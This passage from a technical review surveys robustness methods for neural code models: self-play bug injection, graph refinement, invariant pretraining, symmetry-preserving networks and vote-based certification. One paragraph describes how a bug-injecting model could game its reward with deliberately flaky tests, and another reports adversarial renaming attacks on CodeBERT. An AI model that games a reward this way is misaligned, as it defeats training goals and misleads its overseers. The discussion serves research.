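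BugLab learned to select changes, but only from a fixed list that its developers wrote. The selector can use the wrong variable, swap the arguments of a call, replace an operator, or replace one of a few common values such as `True` or `0`.

The table shows the percentage of test cases that the better of two network designs handled correctly, which for a buggy function means finding and repairing the bug:

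| Training | Random test bugs | 2,374 real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of random bugs | 62.4 | 20.0 |
| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Bugs chosen by the selector | 69.6 | 24.2 |
| The same, plus behaviour-preserving changes | 70.3 | 26.4 |

Choosing difficult bugs improved the first design by 0.2 points on random bugs and 3.0 on real ones, and the second design by 0.1 and 3.4 points. The behaviour-preserving changes, such as renaming variables, improved the first design by another 2.2 points on real bugs but made the second 0.8 points worse, so their benefit is uncertain.

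Two problems from BugLab come up again in later systems. First, the selector's bugs became harder but not more realistic. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of them, compared with 11.9% of the real bugs, and wrong comparison operators made up 7.4%, compared with 17.1%. Second, BugLab treated every change as a mistake without running any tests, so some of the changes it labeled as bugs weren't bugs. For example, the detector suggested changing `x.find(y) <= -1` to `x.find(y) == -1`, which makes no difference because `find` never returns a number below −1. When Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 of the detector's warnings about popular Python packages, only 19 pointed to real bugs.

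### Self-play with tests as the oracle

More recent systems replace the fixed list with a language model that can edit the code freely, and they run tests to confirm that the edits broke something. The same model, or a copy of it, then tries to fix the code. This is called self-play, after the game programs that learned by playing against themselves.

These studies mainly measure how well a model repairs code. They don't test whether it gives the same answer after a label-preserving modification, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness. But they show what happens when a model invents its own training cases over a long period. Part of the 2020 remark is about this, and Auto-SPT can't test that part because it has only one round of invention.

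*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one 32-billion-parameter model as both a bug injector and a solver. The injector explores a code repository, works out how to run the tests, and submits a change that introduces a bug. It then submits a second change that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. The solver sees the broken code and the tests that the injector removed or weakened, and has to make all the tests pass.

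Automatic checks reject a bug unless tests that used to pass now fail. They also restore each changed file on its own, and if this doesn't fix at least one failing test, the file wasn't part of the bug and the submission is invalid. The solver earns +1 for a complete repair and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

```
−1              if the bug fails the checks
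−0.8            if s = 0 or s = 1
1 − 1.8 · s     otherwise
```

When the solver makes eight attempts at each bug, the injector earns 0.775 for a bug repaired once and −0.575 for one repaired seven times. The injector's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate is about 20%. At much lower rates, all eight attempts would often fail and the injector would receive the penalty.

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it also outscored the same model trained on issues and tests that people had written or selected.

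When Wei and colleagues simply asked the injector for bugs, it settled on one-line changes such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing such removals with bugs made by undoing past changes in the repository's history worked best. To keep the supply from running out, the system also turned failed repairs into new bugs for the solver.

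The reward for difficulty mattered very little, since an injector that earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate from a handful of attempts is too noisy to teach the injector what makes a bug hard. Fresh bugs did matter, since a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one trained with full self-play. As in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, much of the benefit seems to come from a supply of varied cases, and less from picking the hardest.

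A cleverer injector might even make things worse by finding ways to earn its reward that teach the solver little or nothing. Wei and colleagues point out that it could write a test that fails at random 80% of the time, which would produce its ideal success rate whatever the solver did. If the rules required deterministic tests, it could compute the "random" result from the text of the solution. It could also stick to one narrow skill and keep raising the difficulty, for instance by asking for the product of longer and longer numbers. Wei and colleagues recommend tying the injector to large and varied real repositories, and not training it long enough to find such strategies.

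### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the reward for generating bugs does not depend on whether a person or another model would ever make such mistakes. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, could make any edit to short Python programs. It earned the full reward if some of four repair attempts succeeded and others failed.

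They tested the result on 127 programming tasks, each with four broken versions. For one, a person put a bug into a correct program. For another, a person edited a faulty program from a language model. The other two were incorrect solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder and the stronger gpt-oss-20b.

During self-play, the generator's bugs became harder and the fixer got better at repairing them. On the four realistic sources, the fixer improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

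Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses a pool of 900 reference bugs from the same four kinds of source, taken from the training tasks. The generator earns a bonus when its edits resemble those in the pool, and the fixer sometimes gets a reference bug to repair instead of a generated one. The table shows the percentage of bugs each model repaired:

| Training | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Human | Human-edited | Average |
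|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Generator frozen, reference bugs included | 10.2 | 12.6 | 58.3 | 30.7 | 27.9 |
| Self-play | 8.7 | 12.6 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 21.3 | 21.3 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

Most of the gain from anchoring is on errors made by language models. On human bugs the gain is 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. The size of the drift is also uncertain. Self-play beats the untrained model on all four sources in this table, but falls far below it in another comparison in the same paper, where self-play averages 20.9% and repairs 31.7% of the human bugs.

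These results come closer than most to comparing the two routes in the 2020 remark. A model that trained on reference bugs alongside bugs from a frozen generator gained 2.1 points over no training. A model that invented its own bugs without any reference gained 3.3 points, and one that both trained on reference bugs and invented its own gained 10.3. The bonus for resemblance and the reference bugs in the fixer's training helped much only when combined. Adding just the bonus to ordinary self-play gave an average of 30.9%, and adding just the reference bugs gave 29.5%.

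Choi and colleagues also tried self-play with a restricted generator, which could only choose among predefined changes to the program's syntax tree. This method averaged 23.4%, below the untrained model and well below the 29.1% for free editing. On DebugBench, a separate collection of buggy programs, it scored 56.6%, compared with 55.0% without training, 58.7% for free editing and 60.3% for anchored self-play. In this setting, letting the model invent changes worked better than limiting it to changes that people had defined, although the result may depend on which changes the restricted generator could choose from.

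### Bugs that are too hard to learn from

Difficulty can also hinder learning. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 generated bugs, each with four repair attempts. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on 3. Its training method, like that of Choi and colleagues, compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a bug when every attempt gets the same reward. This happened with 79.4% of the bugs.

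SWE-growth adds a teacher, a stronger model that doesn't change during training. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student trains on the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries the selected bugs again. If its results on a bug are now mixed and the teacher still does better, the student trains on that bug with reinforcement learning. The injector earns a reward when the student can use its bug for either kind of training.

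This reward made the bugs easier to repair, so the best training cases here did not come from the injector that wrote the hardest bugs. After the injector's training, the student repaired 24.0% of the bugs in all four attempts, up from 8.7%, and the teacher repaired 60.0%, up from 39.1%.

| Training, after two rounds | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
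| Self-play with teacher's repairs added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, which none of the training covered. For self-play without a teacher, Liang and colleagues used their own version of Wei and colleagues' method. Their version gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.8 for the original. They used a different model and a much smaller training run, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that the benefit of self-play depends heavily on scale or on details of the set-up.

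SWE-growth beats self-play with a teacher by 1.8 and 2.5 points. The difference is statistically significant across three evaluation runs, but those runs don't measure how much the results would vary if the whole training were repeated. The training also used very little data. In the first full round, the student learned from 36 examples of single actions and then from nine bugs through reinforcement learning.

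### What the inventing model brings with it

All of these systems start with some existing material. The injector in Wei and colleagues' system receives real repositories, though no list of tests or issues, and its best bugs came partly from undoing changes that developers had made. By comparison, they write, a person with only a Python interpreter could work out all the intricacies of the language but could not gain the knowledge that real codebases contain. Applied to the 2020 remark, this distinction means that a search with an interpreter or compiler could in principle uncover every language feature, while library conventions and typical mistakes have to come from data.

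In the work of Choi and colleagues, the reference pool strongly affected which kinds of bug the model learned to repair. With only human bugs in the pool, the model repaired 67.5% of human bugs but only 11.8% of Qwen's errors. With the mixed pool, it repaired 65.0% and 21.3%, respectively. Fifty reference bugs were enough for an improvement, and larger pools helped more. Inventing bugs reduced the number of examples that people had to collect.

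SWE-growth started with 101 resolved issues from 92 repositories. Increasing this to 1,000 issues raised the best score on SWE-bench Pro from 32.0% to 33.3% but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench from 17.5% to 16.1%. Before self-play began, the student had also trained on successful repairs by another model, Kimi K3. Without this training, it reached 30.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 15.8% on Terminal-Bench after two rounds, so the training accounts for 1.2 and 1.4 points of the final scores.

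But the student did more than copy its teacher. In an experiment without the Kimi K3 repairs, Liang and colleagues used a weaker teacher. It solved 192 of 688 tasks, and the untrained student solved 195. After one round the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. Some of those 25 may be luck, since a model can fail a task on one try and solve it on another.

Auto-SPT depends on outside data in a less visible way. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the 20 new kinds of rule from five example programs at a time and from what it had learned about Python in training. A model trained on many generators can easily write a rule that inserts them. The same method would probably have worked poorly in Gleam or MoonBit unless the model could also read the documentation and test what it wrote. Both languages are new, and models solved almost none of the tasks that Giagnorio and colleagues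 set in them.

When a model invents the modifications, coverage therefore depends less on the small training corpus and more on the much larger corpus that the inventing model was trained on. This is a big advantage for a common language. A current language model can write JavaScript's generators and arrow functions, so it could write rules that add them to the 1,000 programs of the 2020 experiment, and the TypeScript compiler could label the results. This would directly test whether automatic discovery can remove errors like the last ones Bielik and Vechev found, but none of these studies attempted it.

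## Reducing what has to be covered

Collecting more programs and inventing more modifications both add training data. Another approach is to make each of the model's answers depend on less of the program. The type of `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` depends on which function the code calls, not on the variable names. If the name `hex` can't influence the model's answer, renaming it can't cause an error, and the training data doesn't need examples of that renaming.

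### Cutting edges in the program graph

Bielik and Vechev reduce what has to be covered with a method they call representation refinement. It works on the three networks in their experiment that read the program as a graph. Each node in the graph has a type, such as "identifier", and a value, such as `hex`. Refinement removes as many edges as it can while keeping the model's loss about the same. A node with no path to the predicted position can't affect the answer.

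Refinement chooses which edges to keep by looking only at each edge's feature, meaning the type of the edge (for example, a syntax-tree edge) and the types of the two nodes it connects. If the choice depended on the whole program, an edit anywhere could change it and, through it, the answer. Edges with the same feature are either all kept or all removed, across all programs. Features don't include the nodes' values, so renaming a variable doesn't change which edges are kept.

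The method first scores every node for each training sample to find the features that matter. A node's score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the node, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. Nodes that score above a threshold count as relevant, and each needs a path to the predicted node.

The method finds these paths by solving a flow problem. Each relevant node sends out an amount of flow equal to 100 times its score, and all the flow has to arrive at the predicted node. Every feature q has a capacity c_q, which limits the flow on each edge with that feature:

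```
minimise     Σ_q c_q
subject to   0 ≤ flow on an edge with feature q ≤ c_q
             r_v + flow into v = flow out of v,  for every node v
```

Here r_v is the amount that node v sends out. It is negative at the predicted node, where the flow ends, and zero at irrelevant nodes. Refinement keeps the features whose capacity is above zero in the solution. Each capacity belongs to a feature rather than a single edge, so a path that uses the same kind of edge twice needs no more capacity than one that uses it once. This favours solutions with few features. The solver handles all the training samples together, and in the experiments it always took less than a second.

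### A six-node example

Bielik and Vechev illustrate the calculation with a graph of six nodes, in which the model has to predict a label for node 1. The gradient gives node 1 itself a score of 0.3 and node 6 a score of 0.7. Node 1 needs no path to itself, so only node 6 sends out any flow:

```
r_6 = 70,   r_1 = −70,   all others 0
flow:         node 6 → node 3 → node 1, with 70 on each edge
capacities:   70 for the features q3 and q7, 0 for all others
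```

Keeping q3 and q7 preserves the path from node 6 and cuts off node 2 and everything below it. An edge from node 5 to node 2 also survives, although this prediction doesn't need it. Nodes 3 and 5 are both type B and nodes 1 and 2 are both type A, so 3 → 1 and 5 → 2 are both syntax-tree edges from a B to an A. A rule that uses only features therefore can't keep one and remove the other.

The extra edge does no harm here. Information from node 5 stops at node 2, because the edge from node 2 to node 1 runs from an A to an A, and refinement has removed that feature. The extra edge would matter if the model also had to predict a label for node 2. More detailed features could distinguish the two edges, but then the choice of edges would depend on more of the program, so more edits could change that choice.

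### What is left to check

After refinement, Δ(x) only needs to include modifications at positions that can still reach the prediction. In the example, these are nodes 1, 3 and 6. Suppose each node's value could be replaced by any of ten others. The whole graph would then have 11⁶ = 1,771,561 versions, but only 11³ = 1,331 combinations of values at these three nodes could affect the prediction. A computer could try them all, and if the model were right every time, that would prove it robust to these replacements, which random testing can't do.

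Bielik and Vechev propose such checks as an extension of their method. The checks would work for a finite set of renamings or constants but not for inserted code, because a modification can add any amount of code and the new nodes may have edges that refinement keeps. For graphs too large to enumerate, Bielik and Vechev point to interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. Making it precise on realistic networks was an open problem.

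Their graph transformer reduced dependencies in another way, by learning how many steps of message passing each node needs. Half the nodes used three or fewer. Information moves one edge per step, so these nodes can't depend on anything more than three edges away.

An unfamiliar language feature can make refinement harmful. Refinement can keep only edge features that occur in the training programs, so a node type missing from those programs loses all its edges. A new combination of familiar parts can also cause problems, because the gradient measures relevance only on the training programs. If none of them uses `this` inside an arrow function, the type of `this.n` never depends on the kind of surrounding function in the training data. Refinement may then remove the edges that show the kind of function, and the model cannot tell `next` from `prev` in the earlier `counter` object. The near-perfect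 model behind the 2020 remark used refinement, and its few remaining errors were on unfamiliar structure.

### Training for similar representations

Refinement removes information before the network reads it. A gentler alternative is to leave the input as it is and train the network to represent equivalent programs in nearly the same way. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, did this with CodeBERT and three other models of about 125 million parameters. They continued the models' general training on Java and Python functions, modified by six rules:

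- rename all variables at random
- turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop, or the reverse
- replace `x++` with `x += 1`, or `x += 1` with `x = x + 1`
- negate the condition of an `if` statement and swap its branches

Part of the loss rewards the model for filling in hidden tokens, as in its original training. The rest is contrastive. Let s_j be the similarity between the model's representations of a program and of program j in the same batch. For each variant p of the program, the contrastive loss is

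```
−ln( e^(s_p / 0.1)  /  Σ_j e^(s_j / 0.1) )
```

averaged over its variants. If a program has a similarity of 0.9 to its only variant and 0.8 to the only other program in the batch, the loss is about 0.31. If the similarity to the other program falls to 0.2, the loss is about 0.001. Earlier methods compared programs in pairs, and when two variants of the same function were in one batch, they could treat them as different programs and push them apart. He and colleagues label every function with a code computed from its original text, so all its variants count as equivalent.

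The test programs had all six rules applied in sequence, whereas each training example had only one modification. The median score on modified programs rose by 8.07 points for clone detection and by 3.56 points for identifying which problem a program solves. These gains recovered a median of only 29.6% and 8.7%, respectively, of what the models had lost through modification. Scores also rose in C and C++, although this stage of training used neither language.

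In the results He and colleagues report, training on modified code seems to have helped at least as much as contrastive learning, which they call the main source of the improvement. On modified programs in four clone-detection datasets, CodeBERT averaged 48.7. Further training on original and modified code without the contrastive loss raised this to 52.6, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 55.8. More than half of the gain therefore came without the contrastive loss, although the longer training itself may account for some of that. All the results come from single runs, and nobody compared the method with modifying the programs only when training for the final task.

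The protection has been measured only for the six rules used in training, and it has not been proved. The loss covers generators and arrow functions only if a rule produces an equivalent version of them. A rule that doesn't always preserve a program's behavior can even train the model to ignore a real difference. In Python, for example, `x += e` can change an existing list that other variables also refer to, while `x = x + e` creates a new one, and this difference is hidden if the model is trained to represent both in the same way.

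### Writing an equivalent program first

A model that writes code can express the same idea in its output. *SEMREP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, QwQ-32B, to rewrite programs without changing their behaviour. The model earned a reward if the new version compiled and gave the same outputs on a set of tests, and the system rejected exact copies. In further training, the model learned to make edits that a user requests. Given an editing task, the finished model first writes an equivalent program and then edits that.

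Li and colleagues tested robustness by changing the comments, syntax and formatting of editing tasks from real projects. "Same outcome" in the table is the share of tasks where the model's success or failure stayed the same. The scores on the original tasks come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

| Model | Solved, original tasks | Solved, modified tasks | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
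| QwQ-32B | 50.93% | 47.22% | 76.85% |
| Trained only to edit, for equally long | 53.70% | 50.93% | 75.00% |
| SemRep | 57.41% | 53.70% | 88.89% |

These percentages are all consistent with a set of 108 tasks. SemRep had the same outcome before and after modification on 15 more tasks than the model trained only to edit. But it still solved four fewer tasks after modification than before, and the other two models solved four and three fewer. SemRep's individual results were more stable, but its average loss was about the same as the other models'. Some of the changed outcomes may be due to chance, and running each model twice on the unmodified tasks would show how many.

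SemRep isn't limited to a fixed list of modifications, because the model can rewrite code in any way that passes the tests. This could help with an unfamiliar construct if the model can still replace it with a more common equivalent. But the tests reveal a mistake in the rewritten code only if they run the affected part, and Li and colleagues note that this kind of check "lacks a soundness guarantee".

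### Building the symmetry into the network

The design of a network can guarantee that two equivalent programs get the same answer for some modifications, which neither kind of training can do. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SymC, a network whose answer can't change when somebody reorders independent statements, such as `x = 2; y = 4`.

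SymC is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. In a transformer, each token takes in information from the others, with weights that depend on their contents and usually also on their positions in the text. SymC uses positions only within a statement. Between statements, it uses distances in a dependence graph, in which an edge connects two statements if one reads or overwrites a variable that the other writes, or determines whether the other runs:

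```
weight of token j for token i  ∝  exp( match between i and j

+ distance in the dependence graph )
```

Swapping `x = 2` and `y = 4` doesn't change the contents of either statement or any distance in the graph, so each token keeps the same representation and only the order of the representations changes. This property is called equivariance. If the last step averages the representations, their order doesn't affect the answer, which is called invariance.

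Pei and colleagues tested several models on predicting a Java function's name from its body, before and after such reordering:

| Model | F1, original | F1, reordered | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| Code Llama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7% |

The 0% is mathematically guaranteed for any test programs. The reordering changed many of the other models' answers but hardly affected the average score, so about as many answers seem to have improved as got worse.

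The guarantee covers only reorderings that leave the dependence graph intact. SymC's software cautiously treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it misses many harmless reorderings. The extra edges this adds to the graph can remove symmetries, although the paper argues that they can only add them. For example, two unconnected statements can swap places, but an edge from one to the other removes that symmetry.

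Inserting or deleting code is outside the guarantee too, because the theory requires every modification to have an inverse within the same set. Pei and colleagues suggest that renaming would fit, since it just permutes the vocabulary. A later network by Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, provides exact invariance to renaming. It makes one copy of the input for each variable and marks that variable in one way and all the others in another:

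```
input:             red = v >> 16
copy for red:      THIS = OTHER >> 16
copy for v:        OTHER = THIS >> 16
```

The same network weights process every copy, and the copies exchange information through averages. Renaming `v` to `n` produces the same two copies, so the answer can't change, even if `n` never appeared in training. Işık and Li prove this for any renaming of interchangeable symbols. They tested the network on copying sequences and on logic formulas, where it beat GPT-5.2 at one task. They didn't test it on program code, where names like `parseInt` have a fixed meaning and somebody would have to separate them from the interchangeable ones.

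For an unfamiliar language feature, SymC's guarantee depends on whether its dependence analysis handles that feature correctly. If the analysis doesn't account for a generator pausing at `yield` and letting other code run, it might treat the statements before and after the `yield` as independent. SymC would then have to give the same answer for two programs that behave differently.

### Voting over renamed copies

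Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, left the model unchanged. Their method, ENBECOME, makes 100 copies of a program and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in a random 90% of the identifiers in each copy. It then takes a majority vote over the model's 100 answers. An attacker's carefully chosen name rarely survives these edits.

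The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against CodeBERT. Only CODA changes more than names.

| Attack | Find flaws, no vote | Find flaws, with vote | Detect clones, no vote | Detect clones, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.1% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| ALERT | 46.8% | 8.7% | 17.7% | 1.4% |
| CODA | 44.4% | 11.7% | 38.1% | 1.7% |

These reductions were measured in experiments, and an attack designed to defeat the vote might do better. Checking a function for flaws also took longer with the vote, at 0.72 seconds compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for models made more robust through training.

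Han and colleagues also calculate a certified radius, which is the number of identifiers an attacker can change without changing the result of the vote. The idea comes from image recognition. As *Position* (2025) explains, the software there adds random noise to many copies of an image, and the share of copies that get each label determines how large a change the combined answer can withstand. For code, suppose a program has h identifiers, each copy hides all but k of them, and the attacker changes r. If none of the k visible names is among those the attacker changed, the copy looks the same with or without the attack. The probability that at least one of them is among the changed names is

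```
β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The method certifies r if

```
(lower bound on the winning share)  −  β · (upper bound on it)  >  0.5
```

For example, let h be 10 and k be 1, so β = r/10. If all 100 copies get the same answer, the lower bound is 0.933 at the paper's confidence level, and the upper bound is almost 1. The left side is then about 0.53 for r = 4 and 0.43 for r = 5, so the certified radius is 4. In the experiments, the radius averaged 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers for finding flaws and 2.39 out of 8.20 for detecting clones.

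However, the proof doesn't apply to the method as tested. It assumes that each copy completely hides the chosen names, but ENBECOME only edits some of their characters. `hex` might become `hQx` and `color` might become `colr`, so the copies of the original and the attacked program still differ. Replacing the chosen names with neutral placeholders would satisfy the assumption, but the input would contain fewer meaningful names, so the model's accuracy and the radius could change. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent. Replacing the product with β alone would correct this and make almost no difference in the example. Until somebody makes these corrections and repeats the experiments, the reported radii are estimates rather than guarantees.

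### Does removing information cost accuracy?

Sometimes it has to. Consider two functions whose parameters, according to type annotations hidden from the model, are a boolean and a number:

```
(isOpen) => isOpen
(count) => count
```

The functions are identical apart from the names. A model that ignores names has to give both parameters the same type or abstain, while a model that reads names could get both right. But it would change its answer if `isOpen` were renamed to `count`, although the parameter would still be a boolean. Any model that is robust to renaming has to give up this clue and loses accuracy as a result, whatever method produced the model. This is why the option to abstain matters so much in the 2020 experiment.

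When the rest of the program determines the answer, ignoring the name need not reduce accuracy and can remove a source of mistakes. In the experiments, the effect on accuracy differed between models. When Bielik and Vechev applied their full method and required an answer for every sample, the graph transformer's accuracy was 86.6%, down from 88.3% with adversarial training alone, while its robustness rose from 50.0% to 62.3%. The GGNN improved on both measures. The full method also uses abstention and trains several models, so these changes can't be attributed to refinement alone.

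Models with invariant pretraining were more accurate in 30 of 32 comparisons on unmodified programs, and the larger of the two losses was 0.30 points. With ENBECOME, CodeBERT's accuracy at finding flaws rose slightly, from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract describes this as a drop. Code Llama's accuracy fell from 48.16% to 45.75%, and by 4.26 points on another dataset. The larger models may have relied more on the meaning of the names that the vote scrambles.

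Pei and colleagues ran the cleanest test, comparing SymC with two networks of exactly the same size at predicting which region of memory an instruction uses. SymC scored 36.4% higher than the network that used the ordinary order of instructions, and 14.5% higher than the one that ignored order altogether. Removing the irrelevant part of the order helped, but removing all of it also discarded useful information. SymC also did much better when only its final step discarded the order of the list than when earlier layers did.

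### What a guarantee leaves out

If neither renaming nor reordering ever changes a model's answer for any program, then no sequence of renamings and reorderings can change it. Exact guarantees like these, unlike tests, remove the need to search through the sequences. Adversarial training takes so much computation because there are so many of them. A certified radius for renaming doesn't combine with other modifications in this way, because inserting a line means recalculating the radius for the new program.

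A guarantee covers only the modifications it names, and measured results on other modifications are mixed. Pei and colleagues also tested renaming, loop changes and other modifications that SymC's design doesn't cover. SymC did 16.1% better than GPT-4, but Code Llama, which has about 100 times as many parameters as SymC and was trained on far more code and text, did 10% better than SymC. ENBECOME's vote reduced the success of CODA's structural changes almost as much as it reduced the success of renaming. But CODA also renames variables, so scrambling the names may have undone that part of the attack.

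Even for the modifications it covers, a guarantee of invariance means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The GGNN in the function-naming test changed fewer answers than any other model except SymC, but its F1 was 1.6. In the `counter` example, all 100 renamed copies would contain the same arrow function, so a model trained without examples of `this` in an arrow function could give `this.n` the wrong type in every copy. A unanimous vote produces the largest radius, even if the answer is wrong. ENBECOME reports a radius only when the vote matches the known correct answer, but outside a test set the correct answer is unknown.
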